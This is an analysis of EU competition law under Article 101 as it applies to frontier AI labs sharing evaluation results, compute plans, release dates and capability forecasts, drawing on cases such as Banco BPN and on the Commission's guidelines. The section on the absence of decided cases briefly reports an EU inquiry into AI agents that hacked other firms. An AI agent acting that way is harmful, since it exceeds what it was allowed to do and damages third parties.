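# AI evaluation results and capability forecasts as commercially sensitive information under EU competition law

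## What AI labs might share and what Article 101 forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's rule against coordination between competing firms. It is best known for prohibiting cartels that fix prices or divide markets, but it also covers rivals sharing information that reveals how they will act on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, enforces the article alongside national competition authorities and courts.

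A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call them labs, but they are large commercial firms competing for the same customers. Safety researchers, and at times the labs themselves, want the labs to tell each other more about how dangerous their newest models are, how much computing power is going into the next ones, when those will be released, and how soon they expect AI to reach a worrying level of ability. Some of this information has no bearing on how a lab will compete, but some would reveal much of its business plan.

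### Four kinds of information

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. If a lab told a rival that its unreleased model had just broken into a simulated company network from start to finish, which its previous model never managed, the lab would be sharing a commercially sensitive result. The labs' best-known joint exercise, a 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, was less sensitive. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that it covered only publicly released models, and thinks fear of regulators may be the reason.

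A compute plan is a developer's plan for the chips, data centres and computing time it will use to train and run models. A lab might share its plan by telling another lab how many chips it will have running by next summer and how many will go to its next large training run. In *AI & Antitrust*, a study of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, Hua and Belfield (2021) discuss a version of this sharing called compute accounting, in which labs monitor each other's use of computing power. They single it out as risky because computing power is a large part of a lab's costs.

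Release timelines are dates or plans for launching a model or holding it back. Hua and Belfield give the example of a "heads-up", in which one lab notifies another before publishing research or releasing a product, so that the other can object if it sees a danger. The wish for such notices goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI first announced its language model GPT-2 without knowing whether or how quickly other labs would publish something similar. Its researchers later called for better communication channels between organisations.

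Capability forecasts estimate when one firm's AI models, or the whole industry's, will reach a stated level of ability or risk. A promise in OpenAI's charter depends on such a forecast. The company says it will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. (OpenAI defines this as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying that trigger requires a two-year forecast of a competitor's research, which the competitor is usually best placed to make.

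Felstead argues that sharing would improve safety because joint testing would catch behaviour that one lab's own tests miss, and reports of accidents and near misses would keep other labs from repeating them. Sharing could also give labs earlier warning of dangers. If one lab finds that a model has picked up a hacking skill nobody trained it for, a competitor training a similar model has reason to look for the same skill before release. Sharing might also reduce the pressure to race. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that even if one lab wants to be careful, "others can still cut corners to catch up". On this view, a lab that could see its rivals being careful would feel less need to hurry. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a similar argument,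 that industry-led practices developed alongside government oversight could avoid a "race to the bottom".

The same information would also be commercially useful to a rival. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, from the European policy think tank cep, describes a market in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete more vigorously than its researchers had expected, with computing power as the worst bottleneck. In such a market, a competitor's chip count is a rough guide to how large a model it can train next and how many customers it can serve. A lab that knows a competitor's launch date can decide when to cut prices or whether to wait. A strong test result on an unreleased model hints at how good the model is and when it will be released, and a forecast shows how confident a lab is in its own research.

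The argument that sharing information would reduce pressure to race is hard to reconcile with competition law, which would treat this as reduced pressure to compete. Labs might be able to remove the commercial content from information about blind spots and warnings and keep the safety benefit. But when the benefit comes from each lab knowing that the others will not rush, removing the information about future conduct would also remove the benefit.

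### What the article prohibits

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between "undertakings", decisions by their associations, and concerted practices that may affect trade between Member States and "have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". Nearly every term here has its own case law, and a few matter a good deal for AI.

An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, which means offering goods or services on a market. Hua and Belfield explain that a non-profit can qualify if private firms do or could provide the same thing, so an unusual charter or a public-benefit mission does not exempt a lab. They expect EU law to treat the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to which many AI companies belong, as an undertaking. Companies within one group count as a single undertaking, so Article 101 does not restrict what Google DeepMind shares with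 Google.

The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a summary of the law for a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in June 2026, says that competitors include potential as well as actual ones. This matters to labs because much of what they might discuss concerns models that are not yet on sale. Hua and Belfield add that it may be hard to define the market for a product still in the laboratory, but that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, does not require a market definition in every Article 101 case. Two firms training rival models therefore cannot rely on the argument that there is no market yet.

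Firms can form an agreement under Article 101 without signing anything. A shared intention to behave in a certain way is enough, and the courts have found agreements in gentlemen's understandings and simple protocols. In a 1972 case involving the chemicals company ICI, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation.

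The main concern for AI labs is the concerted practice. Suppose one lab's head of research mentions at a closed safety workshop that its next model will ship in March, and someone from another lab hears this and says nothing. If both firms stay on the market, EU law presumes that the listening firm will take the date into account when planning its own launch. To rebut the presumption, that firm has to distance itself publicly, for instance by telling the others clearly that it does not want such information, or report the matter to the authorities. The European Union note confirms that a one-way disclosure can be enough, and so can a single meeting.

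An exchange of information can also infringe Article 101 without being part of a wider cartel, and lawyers call this a standalone exchange. The reasoning is that each firm must decide its own conduct independently, and that normal competition includes strategic uncertainty, meaning a firm doesn't know when, how and how far its rivals will change their conduct. Information that can reduce this uncertainty between competitors is commercially sensitive. Whether a given fact qualifies depends on a fairly detailed test, covered in the next section.

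Article 101 covers restrictions of competition by "object or effect", and what must be proved depends on which kind is alleged. A by-object restriction is coordination harmful enough by its nature that an authority need not prove its effects. The authority must still examine what the firms exchanged, the legal and economic context, and the firms' aims, and give precise reasons why the exchange is harmful enough. For a by-effect restriction, the authority, or a private claimant in court, must show actual or likely harm to something firms compete on, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. The harm must be appreciable, and the firms involved must cover a large enough share of the market that outsiders would not undo it.

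In an AI case, that difference could nearly decide the outcome. An authority that had to prove effects would need to show how a conversation about a biological-weapons test, for example, changed the price or quality of AI models. That would be hard, because both change every few months for unrelated reasons. If the authority can fit the same conversation into the by-object category, it does not have to prove effects. Hua and Belfield think advance notice of a release might well fall into that category, because it concerns future conduct and gives the labs an opportunity to agree on a delay.

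Article 101(3) exempts a restrictive arrangement if it brings efficiency gains, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary to achieve them, and does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The burden of proof shifts to the labs here, and according to the European Union note, by-object restrictions seldom meet these conditions.

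The Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a lab inside a large group, that can mean the turnover of the whole group, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. Customers can also sue for damages, which Hua and Belfield note can far exceed the fine. They consider it unlikely that a serious exchange would stay hidden, since a competitor that has fallen behind has a strong incentive to complain. Felstead, writing about American law, argues that the mere perception of risk deters cautious companies from cooperation that would probably survive a challenge. The same must hold in Europe, given how high the maximum fine is.

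### Conversations in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, and most of these conversations would take place there. Article 101 can still apply. Hua and Belfield set out the grounds on which the EU can claim jurisdiction over foreign firms.

EU competition law applies to coordination that firms put into practice in the EU, wherever they arranged it. The Court of Justice held this in *Wood Pulp* (1988), which concerned producers outside what was then the European Community. In *Intel* (2017), the Court accepted that the law also applies to conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. *Intel* concerned abuse of a dominant position under Article 102, but the question of jurisdiction is the same. A parent company can also be liable for what its European subsidiary does.

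The labs sell their models to European customers, mostly through the same websites and interfaces as everywhere else. If a lab moves a worldwide launch by two months after hearing a rival's plans in San Francisco, it moves the European launch too, and on a plain reading of *Wood Pulp* it has then acted on the exchange inside the EU. An effect on trade between Member States should be easy to show for a service that customers across the EU can buy online. The argument for EU jurisdiction gets weaker as the information becomes less closely related to anything sold in Europe. The Commission would struggle to show immediate and substantial effects in the EU if two labs exchanged information about a system that neither will ever release.

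### No decided case

As of early December 2026, no decision by the Commission, a national competition authority or a court in the EU on the sharing of safety information between AI developers is publicly known. The AI cases that European enforcers have pursued concern other issues. The Commission imposed interim measures on Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI assistants (Ribera, 2026). In April 2026, the Italian competition authority closed investigations of DeepSeek, Mistral AI and NOVA AI after the companies offered commitments on transparency, in particular about their models' tendency to make things up (Linklaters, *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*). *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), a survey of both sides of the Atlantic dated 1 December, focuses on chips, customer lock-in and Nvidia's purchase of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

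Neither of two recent stories supplies the missing precedent. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU may soon investigate both companies, but the investigations would concern AI agents that hacked other firms, and the maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, compared with 10% under competition law. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (Euronews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over coordination between labs, but the suit is a private action in the United States.

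Procedure partly explains the gap. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Firms have since had to judge for themselves whether an arrangement is lawful. Constantin adds that nobody has asked Brussels to clear AI safety talks, even though Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington for a narrow waiver during the 2026 debate about slowing AI development.

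Officials' public statements give the labs little guidance and do not amount to a legal position on sharing test results. Ribera told a conference in New York on 17 September 2026 that a key focus of her mandate has been to stop large technology companies from extending their existing dominance into AI, according to an extract published by the European Commission. The headline of Law360's report, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, attributes to her a view close to the opposite of the argument that racing between labs makes AI less safe. A senior American official quoted in the same report was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The absence of cases does not make sharing test results lawful. The labs' best-known joint evaluation covered models that were already publicly available,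 so the exchanges most likely to raise competition concerns may not have happened yet, or may have happened where authorities could not see them.

### What binds and what merely informs

There is no ruling on this point, so any answer has to draw on sources of unequal authority. Judgments of the Court of Justice have the most authority because its reading of Article 101 binds the Commission and all national courts and authorities. The most useful judgment is *Banco BPN* (2024), which concerned a standalone exchange of information between banks in Portugal.

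The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines deal with cooperation between competitors, and chapter 6 covers information exchange. They are far more detailed than the judgments, but they bind only the Commission, which cannot depart from them without good reason. A national judge or the Court of Justice may disagree with them. The European Union note cites a judgment for the proposition that exchanges reducing uncertainty about rivals' future conduct can be by-object restrictions. It cites the Guidelines for the proposition that technical issues relevant to an industry in general are usually not commercially sensitive. A lab that wants to share test results would like to rely on the second proposition, which has weaker authority.

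Cases from other industries set binding principles, but they apply to AI only by analogy. The EU courts have dealt with exchanges of information about production capacity and demand forecasts, and the Commission with one about the characteristics of future cars. A lawyer would have to argue that a data centre under construction is like a factory's capacity, or that a forecast of AI progress is like a forecast of demand, and could lose. A Commission decision that no court has reviewed carries less weight than a court ruling, though it shows how the Commission thinks.

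The other sources can inform a judge but do not bind one. Hua and Belfield apply Article 101 directly to AI labs, which few others have done, but they wrote before both the 2023 Guidelines and *Banco BPN*. Felstead analyses American law, so only the facts and policy arguments are relevant here. The labs' policies and published test reports are evidence of what they already disclose, which affects how much uncertainty a private exchange would remove. Economic studies and formal models can help show whether an exchange would weaken competition or make a race between labs safer. They would matter most in a by-effect case or under Article 101(3), where someone has to prove the exchange's effects.

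## The legal test for sensitive information between competitors

Article 101 does not mention information. Over about fifty years, the Court of Justice developed the rule against competitors revealing their plans to each other, in cases about sugar, tractors, mobile phones and bananas. It stated the rule most fully in *Banco BPN* (2024). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines, add a longer list of factors for deciding whether information is sensitive. The European Union note to the OECD of June 2026 summarises both, but three of its footnotes misprint the *Banco BPN* case number, C-298/22, as C-289/22.

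### Independence and uncertainty

In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court held that each firm must decide for itself how it will act on the market. Under later judgments, this rules out any direct or indirect contact in which a firm influences a competitor's conduct or reveals its own to that competitor, if the object or effect is to create conditions that differ from normal competition. The ban also covers revealing conduct that a firm merely "contemplates adopting". A lab that tells a rival it is considering a spring launch can therefore fall under the rule even if it has not fixed a date.

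Firms may still adapt intelligently to their competitors' current and expected conduct, as the Court confirmed in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment. A lab may read a rival's safety reports, try out its models, and guess from its hiring and building sites when the next model will arrive. It may then bring its own launch forward, but it may not get the release date from the rival.

*Wood Pulp* also held that parallel conduct on its own proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation for it. If three labs postponed releases in the same month after a serious hacking incident, the timing would prove little, because each lab would have had its own reason to wait. An authority would need messages, minutes or witnesses, or at least a consistent set of circumstantial evidence.

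These rules are meant to preserve strategic uncertainty, because firms that don't know what their rivals will do have to prepare for aggressive competition. A lab that fears a competitor will launch a cheaper model next month has a reason to cut its own prices now.

The European Commission describes three ways sharing information can remove competitive pressure. A firm can signal what it would like its competitors to do or how it will react to what they do. Firms can also reach a common understanding without an agreement, because the information leads them to expect the same thing. Once they have an understanding, explicit or not, they can use current or past data to check that everyone is keeping to it and retaliate against a firm that isn't.

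An information exchange can also put firms outside it at a disadvantage if the information is important for competing and the participants cover much of the market. The Commission raised this concern in *Insurance Ireland* (2022) about a pool of claims data that helped car insurers detect fraud. Its participants accounted for 98% of the market. Smaller developers could raise the same objection to a closed group of leading labs that pooled useful safety knowledge, even if no lab in the group learned anything about another's plans.

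### Tractors and credit registers

The harm transparency does depends on how many firms are in the market. In *John Deere* (1998), makers of farm tractors in the United Kingdom had pooled vehicle registration data from which each could see the others' sales. The Commission objected that in a market with so few large sellers, detailed sales figures removed most of the remaining uncertainty, though it did not accuse the makers of fixing prices. The EU courts upheld its decision. Knowing more about the market usually makes sellers compete harder when there are many of them, but the tractor makers were few enough that each could watch the others and respond to any attempt to win customers. The case was about effects on competition, and the Commission still cites it on how to assess them.

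The Court reached the opposite result in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), where Spanish lenders wanted a shared register showing which borrowers had debts and whether they had paid them. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition, as long as the market is not highly concentrated, the system does not identify the lenders, and all lenders can use it on non-discriminatory terms. The information concerned customers and helped lenders new to the market judge whom to lend to. The European Commission uses a similar customer database as an example of an exchange that has no anti-competitive object but may have anti-competitive effects, depending on who can join, how detailed the data are and how often members update them. Charging a fee and requiring members to contribute their own data are both acceptable.

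An AI equivalent would be a shared register of dangerous users, or of attack methods that have worked against several models. It would describe a threat that all developers face and need not reveal what any of them will launch. The labs could meet two of the Court's three conditions by removing the reporting lab's name and giving smaller developers access, but they could not change the third, market concentration. *Asnef-Equifax* therefore supports the idea of such a register without settling whether one run by a handful of leading labs would be lawful.

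### One meeting is enough

Five Dutch mobile operators met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting what they paid dealers for selling subscriptions. The Court held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. One meeting can suffice when companies are coordinating a single change, as the operators were. A model launch is similar, since a rival needs to hear the date only once.

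The operators had discussed payments to dealers, which did not directly concern consumer prices, but the Court did not accept this as a defence. It also applied the presumption that a firm which stays on the market uses what it has heard, even though the operators had met only once. Rebutting this presumption is difficult because the firm has to prove that the information did not influence its decisions.

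To escape the presumption, a firm has to distance itself publicly, meaning in front of the other participants. According to the European Commission, this depends on how they understood the firm's intentions, so it is not enough for a researcher to decide privately to disregard what a rival said over dinner. The Commission advises the firm's representative to say at once that they cannot take part in the discussion and to ask for a change of subject. If the others carry on, the representative should leave in a way that makes the reason obvious and make sure the minutes record the objection.

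When information is shared in a written message, it also matters whether the recipients read it. *Eturas* (2016) concerned a message to users of a shared travel-booking system. The Court held that sending a message does not by itself show that the recipients ought to have known its content. Other evidence may justify presuming that they knew it, but a recipient must have the chance to show that it never received the message, did not look at the relevant part, or looked only after some time. The Commission applies the same reasoning to emails sent to employees' personal addresses. If a lab's launch plan appeared in a chat group with members from several companies, the legal assessment would depend largely on who had opened the message and when.

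The Commission also suggests precautions for meetings between competitors, such as checking the agenda beforehand, bringing a competition lawyer and circulating accurate minutes soon afterwards. A firm that needs sensitive information for a legitimate project can send it to a "clean team", a small group of employees who are not involved in commercial operations and are bound by strict confidentiality rules. At an AI lab, the team might consist of safety researchers with no say over launches or prices. A clean team would be harder to set up where the same senior people approve both the safety assessment and the release.

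### Talking around a decision

In *Dole* (2015), banana importers telephoned each other before setting their weekly reference prices and discussed supply, demand and other factors that would affect those prices. The Court upheld the finding that these talks restricted competition by object, because they reduced each importer's uncertainty about what the others would do next. The infringement did not require an agreement on price. The importers could lawfully have followed the weather and shipping news on their own, or discussed future prices with customers, but they could not discuss the factors behind a pricing decision with a competitor who was about to make the same decision.

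For AI developers, *Dole* is perhaps the most awkward of the older judgments, because safety conversations are often about the inputs to a release decision. Suppose one lab tells another that its new model has passed every cyberattack test and only a biology test remains. The listener now knows the model is nearly ready, even though the first lab gave no date. If that lab usually releases a model three weeks after its last test, the listener can also estimate the release date.

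*HSBC* (2023) concerned bank traders who dealt in financial products linked to euro interest rates. The Court confirmed that Article 101 protects the structure of the market and competition as such, as well as the immediate interests of consumers and individual competitors. An authority therefore need not find a direct link between the information and consumer prices. But it must consider the context, including any evidence from the firms that their exchange helped competition. For example, a market-maker may need some contact with other traders to do its job. The Court set a demanding standard for such evidence, which matters most when an authority alleges a restriction by object.

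### Fourteen Portuguese banks

Until *Banco BPN*, most of this law came from cases where an information exchange accompanied other coordination, or where its effects were at issue. The Portuguese case directly raised the question of when a standalone exchange is a restriction by object.

In September 2019, the Portuguese Competition Authority fined 14 credit institutions a total of €225 million after finding that they had exchanged information about home loans, consumer credit and lending to companies between May 2002 and March 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment in the case, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), describes a comprehensive, reciprocal monthly exchange. The six largest institutions held 83% of Portuguese banking assets in 2013. The authority did not allege that the banks had also fixed prices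 or divided up customers.

The banks told each other their current credit spreads and the changes they intended to make to them. A credit spread is the difference between the interest rate a bank charges a borrower and the rate at which it refinances itself. The banks also shared the risk variables that determine a customer's spread, based on factors such as income and the cost of the property. Finally, they shared their production volumes, which are the amounts each had lent in the previous month, in detailed subcategories not available in that form anywhere else.

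Público's *Bancos agiam em circuito fechado* (2024) describes one of the exchanges in evidence. An employee of the bank BCP asked a counterpart at a mutual savings bank about its plans for charging commissions. Two days later, the counterpart set them out in detail. The next day, the BCP employee revealed her own bank's position, asked how the spreads were looking, and suggested that they continue by telephone. The exchange reads like ordinary office correspondence, and two safety researchers could easily write to each other in much the same tone.

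Most of the banks challenged the fines. They argued that the exchange was not harmful enough in itself to count as a restriction by object, and that the authority should have examined its effects and the regulatory context. The Portuguese competition court asked the Court of Justice for guidance, and the Court answered on 29 July 2024.

#### Confidential and strategic

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a standalone exchange of information can be a restriction by object, and that it is enough for the information to be confidential and strategic. Its digest of the judgment defines confidential information as information "not already known to any economic operator active on the market concerned". This is odd if taken literally, because the firm that shares the information always knows it. A commentary on LexBlog more workably defines it as information that not all firms on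 the market already know. On that reading, a fact known to two labs but not to a third is still confidential.

Information is strategic if, combined with what the participants already know, it can reveal the strategy that some of them intend to follow on a parameter of competition. An authority therefore cannot assess each item in isolation, because a fact that looks innocuous might reveal a lab's strategy to a rival that already has the related information.

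The Court also held that information about the present or the past is strategic if a participant can infer from it "with sufficient precision" what the others will do, or how they would react to a move of its own. *Standalone Information Exchange* (Murray, 2024) explains how this test applied to the banks. Plans to change spreads were plainly strategic. Information on future changes to the risk variables gave a more accurate picture of a bank's pricing. Last month's lending volumes were unlikely to reveal any bank's intentions on their own, but they could still form part of the infringement because a bank could combine them with the spreads and with public information.

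That passage on lending volumes is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone who wants to share test results. A test result describes the past, but its sensitivity depends on how precisely a rival can infer future conduct from it. A lab could share a single score for a model it has already released with much less risk than a series of scores for a model in training, together with the date of the next test.

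#### The aim of the exchange

An authority that alleges a restriction by object must examine the content, context and aims of the exchange. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same three factors in April 2026, in a case about Portuguese football clubs that had agreed not to hire each other's players (*Judgment of the Court*, 2026, headnote).

The Court held in *Banco BPN* that an exchange may be a restriction by object even if nobody presents it as anti-competitive, provided that, given its form and context, the authority can explain it only by an aim contrary to free competition. AI labs discussing a biological-weapons test would have an obvious alternative explanation, but the Court was willing to infer the banks' aim from what they had exchanged. It reasoned that if the banks had told each other about planned changes in spreads, the exchange could only have had the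 objective of distorting competition. Labs that told each other their launch dates might face the same inference, whatever they called the meeting. Murray also notes from the judgment that a legitimate objective does not automatically take an exchange out of the by-object category.

#### Seven arguments

Murray counts seven further arguments that the Court did not accept, although it left parts of two for the Portuguese court to decide.

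| The banks' argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The law required banks to publish this information | The Portuguese court must check whether the banks shared more than the law required, or shared it earlier |
| Contacts were sporadic, perhaps once or twice a year | A single contact can remove uncertainty |
| The exchange allowed useful benchmarking | That may be true of the best management or production methods, but not of confidential future intentions |
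| Spreads are only one component of the price of credit | Coordination on one parameter is enough |
| The changes were about to take effect, and rivals needed weeks to respond | Information that arrives before a change takes effect or becomes public can already reduce uncertainty |
| Nobody showed that a bank changed its prices as a result | For a restriction by object, an authority need not prove effects, or even that anyone used the information |
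| The banks did not reveal the factors behind each level of risk | The Portuguese court must decide whether the tables were clear enough to be useful in combination with the other data |

The Court's answer on timing suggests that there is harm in showing a rival safety results three weeks before a model's release if the early copy reveals that a launch is coming, even though developers often publish such results at release. Its answer on benchmarking is more encouraging for labs, because comparing methods for testing a model looks like comparing production methods, as long as the labs leave out what they intend to do with the results.

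#### What happened to the fines

On 20 September 2024, the Portuguese competition court confirmed the fines. Portugal Resident's *Court confirms €225 million fine for ‘banking cartel’* quotes the judge, Mariana Gomes Machado, calling the offence "very serious". The banks appealed, and on 10 February 2025 the Lisbon Court of Appeal ruled by a majority that the case was time-barred.

The Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa's *Nota à imprensa* (2025), the appeal court's own summary, sets out how the limitation period was calculated. The conduct ended in March 2013. Under the competition law of 2012, the authorities had at most ten years and six months: a basic period of five years, an extension of two and a half years, and three years of suspension. A 2022 law allowed longer suspensions, but the appeal court held that it did not apply, and that asking the Court of Justice for a ruling did not suspend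 the period. The period therefore expired on 1 September 2023, or on 11 February 2024 at the latest if the emergency Covid laws counted. Either way, the case was already time-barred when the Court of Justice answered.

The Competition Authority tried to take the matter to the Constitutional Court, which refused for the last time on 25 August 2025. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that this made the cancellation of the fines final. According to Executive Digest's *Lei para evitar prescrição de processos sobre concorrência pendentes em vigor* (2026), a Portuguese law meant to stop pending competition cases from expiring in the same way took effect in August 2026.

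The leading judgment on standalone exchanges comes from a case in which nobody paid a fine. The Court of Justice's reading of Article 101 still binds national courts, and the Lisbon court did not hold that the exchange was lawful. But the case gives less guidance on the facts than it could have, because no higher Portuguese court reviewed how the competition court applied the test. According to The Portugal Post's *Portuguese Banks Escape €225M in Cartel Fines as Lawsuit Looms*, the president of the Portuguese banking association has argued that the allegations remain legally unproven for this reason. The same outlet reports class actions for borrowers totalling €5.4 billion, though the borrowers would still have to show that the exchange cost them money.

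Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. Murray sees no surprises in the treatment of future, price-related information. The LexBlog commentary describes the judgment as a turning point, because the Court had spent the previous decade trying to limit restrictions by object to conduct that clearly harms competition. Mondaq's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* criticises the ruling for leaving firms less certain of what the law allows. A planned price change is clearly strategic. The uncertainty is mostly about present and past facts from which a clever competitor might infer a plan, which include a good deal of AI safety information.

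### How the Commission judges sensitivity

The European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines are more helpful on these borderline facts. They start from the kind of information that a firm in a competitive market would want to protect. Prices are the obvious example. Costs, capacity, production, quantities, market shares, customers and plans to enter or leave a market can also qualify, as can any other important element of strategy that genuine competitors would have no incentive to reveal to each other. The information need not be true, because a lab that exaggerated its progress to a rival could still influence the rival's plans.

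Detail makes information more sensitive, particularly if it identifies the firm it came from. Aggregated figures are usually safer because they don't show which firm is planning what, but in a very tight and stable oligopoly even an average can reveal something sensitive. The Commission gives the example of colluding firms that exchange only aggregated prices. If the figure falls below a certain level, they know that one of them has undercut the others, and they can all retaliate without finding out which. If a data set covers only three or four labs, each can also subtract its own figure and make a reasonable guess at the rest.

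Raw data may be less sensitive than data already processed into meaningful information, especially if each recipient processes the raw data in its own way. By this reasoning, a file of unscored model answers would be safer to share than a chart of how fast the model is improving. But the labs are good at analysing such files, so sharing the raw answers may be only slightly safer.

A rival can learn little from old information about what a firm will do next, but information does not become historical at a fixed age. The Commission looks at how often firms in the industry renegotiate and how old the data they normally use for decisions are. It suggests that information can count as historical if its age is several times the average length of a pricing cycle or contract. In the British tractor case, it treated company data more than a year old as historical. In a case about Sony, the General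 Court, the EU's lower court, found that past auction results were still highly relevant because they helped firms prepare for future contracts.

AI changes a lot in a year, and a test score from a model that its developer has already replaced twice is probably little help in predicting the next launch. The labs could therefore argue that information stops being commercially sensitive after a few months. That argument would be weaker for a series of old scores that showed how much a lab's models usually improve from one to the next. It would fail for a five-year contract to rent computing power, which may be two years old and still determine what the lab can do next year.

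Publication usually makes information harmless, if competitors and customers can all get it easily. Information that a competitor could in theory collect, but only at a cost that would put it off, does not count as public. Firms can also go wrong by adding to what is already out. A private exchange may reduce uncertainty further if it is more detailed than the published version, takes place more often, or comes with comments on what the others ought to do. Two labs may discuss each other's published safety reports, but they should be careful about explaining what the reports leave out. (Publication is no complete defence either, because firms can use public statements to signal to each other.)

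Frequent exchanges are riskier than occasional ones, but what counts as frequent depends on the market. Petrol stations may change prices several times a day, so a quarterly exchange between them would be infrequent, while the same exchange would be frequent between firms that revise prices a few times a year. Infrequent contact can still be unlawful. In T-Mobile Netherlands, which concerned Dutch mobile operators, the Court of Justice held that even a single meeting can be enough for competitors to coordinate their conduct, depending on the market. Whether the contact restricts competition by object depends on its nature.

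### Technical matters and strategy

The European Commission lists topics that competitors can generally discuss, and the list looks promising for AI safety. It includes the general state of an industry, public policy, and technical questions that concern the whole industry and are not confidential, for example about standards or workers' health and safety. It also includes the characteristics and suitability of particular equipment, and educational, technical or scientific data that are not strategic and benefit consumers.

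The allowance for technical discussions covers only issues that are non-confidential and relevant to the industry in general. Competitors may discuss whether a type of equipment works well, but not a particular company's plans to adopt it. Engineers from two labs could therefore discuss why a certain chip produces errors in long training runs, but not how many of these chips either lab is going to buy. A method for testing whether models can help with cyberattacks is a technical matter for the whole industry, while one lab's unpublished result is confidential. That result may turn out not to be strategic, but calling it technical is not enough to establish this.

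In the Commission's closest example to AI safety, competitors worried about increasingly strict environmental regulation meet regularly to prepare a common position. They can compare the environmental characteristics of their existing products without restricting competition, as long as the information is historical and reveals nothing about anyone's intended strategy. If they start to discuss products in development or how they would react to each other, they might reach an understanding not to sell anything cleaner than the law requires, and the Commission would treat that as a restriction by object.

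The example applies easily to labs preparing a joint response to an AI law. Comparing published test results for models already on sale would be acceptable. Discussing the safeguards planned for the next model would be risky, since each lab might learn that it could do less without falling behind. Safety advocates usually imagine the opposite, that labs will do more once they know the others are doing so too. The example does not cover firms that coordinate on a higher standard, so it should not be read as a ruling against them. But it does show that a worthy subject does not protect a conversation that turns to future products.

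### Frontier AI as a market

Whether an exchange of information is harmful can depend on the market, so the Commission also considers how many firms there are, how hard the market is to enter, how transparent and stable it is, and how similar the firms and their products are.

Several of these features count against the labs. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they can more easily reach an understanding and notice if one of them departs from it. Entry is expensive, mainly because of the computing power required, so the labs would have little to fear from newcomers if they all slowed down. The Court's conclusion in *Banco BPN* referred to markets with high concentration and barriers to entry. The Court accepted that transparency tends to make firms compete harder, but it was referring to markets that are not oligopolies.

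Other features make lasting coordination difficult. Demand is growing quickly and unevenly, and a model that leads the field may be behind a few months later. The companies also differ, since Google has a search and advertising business and its own chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to models. According to the Commission, volatile demand, rapid growth by some firms and frequent entry may mean that a market is too unstable for coordination, or that firms would have to exchange information more often to coordinate. The assessment also depends on how the market is defined, because a market for all AI models would include many more developers than one limited to the handful at the frontier.

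Market transparency is harder to assess because the labs publish quite a lot about models they have released and much less about those in training. In the Commission's view, the more transparent a market already is, the more harmful any further exchange becomes, because so little uncertainty is left. The Commission also says that an exchange which adds little to transparency is less likely to have harmful effects. Both can be true because the harm depends on whether the exchange reveals something competitors don't already know. If the launch date is the one remaining secret, for example, revealing it can do a lot of harm.

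Rapid change is a good reason to doubt that labs could use old test results to keep prices high for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could benefit from a one-off delay. If two labs each learn that the other will wait until autumn to release its next model, both can benefit from waiting even in an unstable market, provided they are confident that nobody else will launch a comparable model over the summer. The small number of rivals gives them that confidence. For information about the timing of the next model, concentration and barriers to entry should therefore weigh more than instability.

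### What an authority must prove

To establish a restriction by object, an authority has to prove that the firms were in contact, and that the information was confidential and could reveal future conduct on something they compete on. It must then explain why the exchange, given its market and aims, was by nature harmful enough to competition to fall into this category, which the Court interprets strictly. But the authority does not have to show that prices rose, or that the information could only have led the firms to act in the same way. Exchanges about matters other than price can also meet the test. The European Union note lists production capacity, commercial strategy, forecasts of demand and sales, and future product characteristics as examples.

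The firms can respond with evidence that their exchange benefited competition. Under *HSBC*, as the European Commission summarises it, the benefits must be demonstrated, relevant, specific to the exchange, and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the exchange was sufficiently harmful. A general statement that cooperation makes AI safer would not be enough. A lab would have to show, for example, that a particular warning allowed a smaller rival to fix a flaw and launch a product it would otherwise have abandoned. Such evidence would not clear the lab, but the authority would then have to carry out a full assessment of effects.

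Firms that pool data can avoid a finding that they restrict competition by object slightly more easily. The Commission says that data-sharing arrangements generally do not restrict competition by object if they have genuine benefits for competition that meet the same standard. In its example, the market is not concentrated, and participants share only the data they need, in aggregated and historical form where possible. The labs could limit their sharing in the same way, but their market is concentrated.

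In a case about effects, the authority compares what happened, or is likely to happen, with what would have happened without the exchange. The Commission cites *John Deere* for this method. There is no fixed percentage of the market that the participants must cover, and the authority need not wait for harm to occur.

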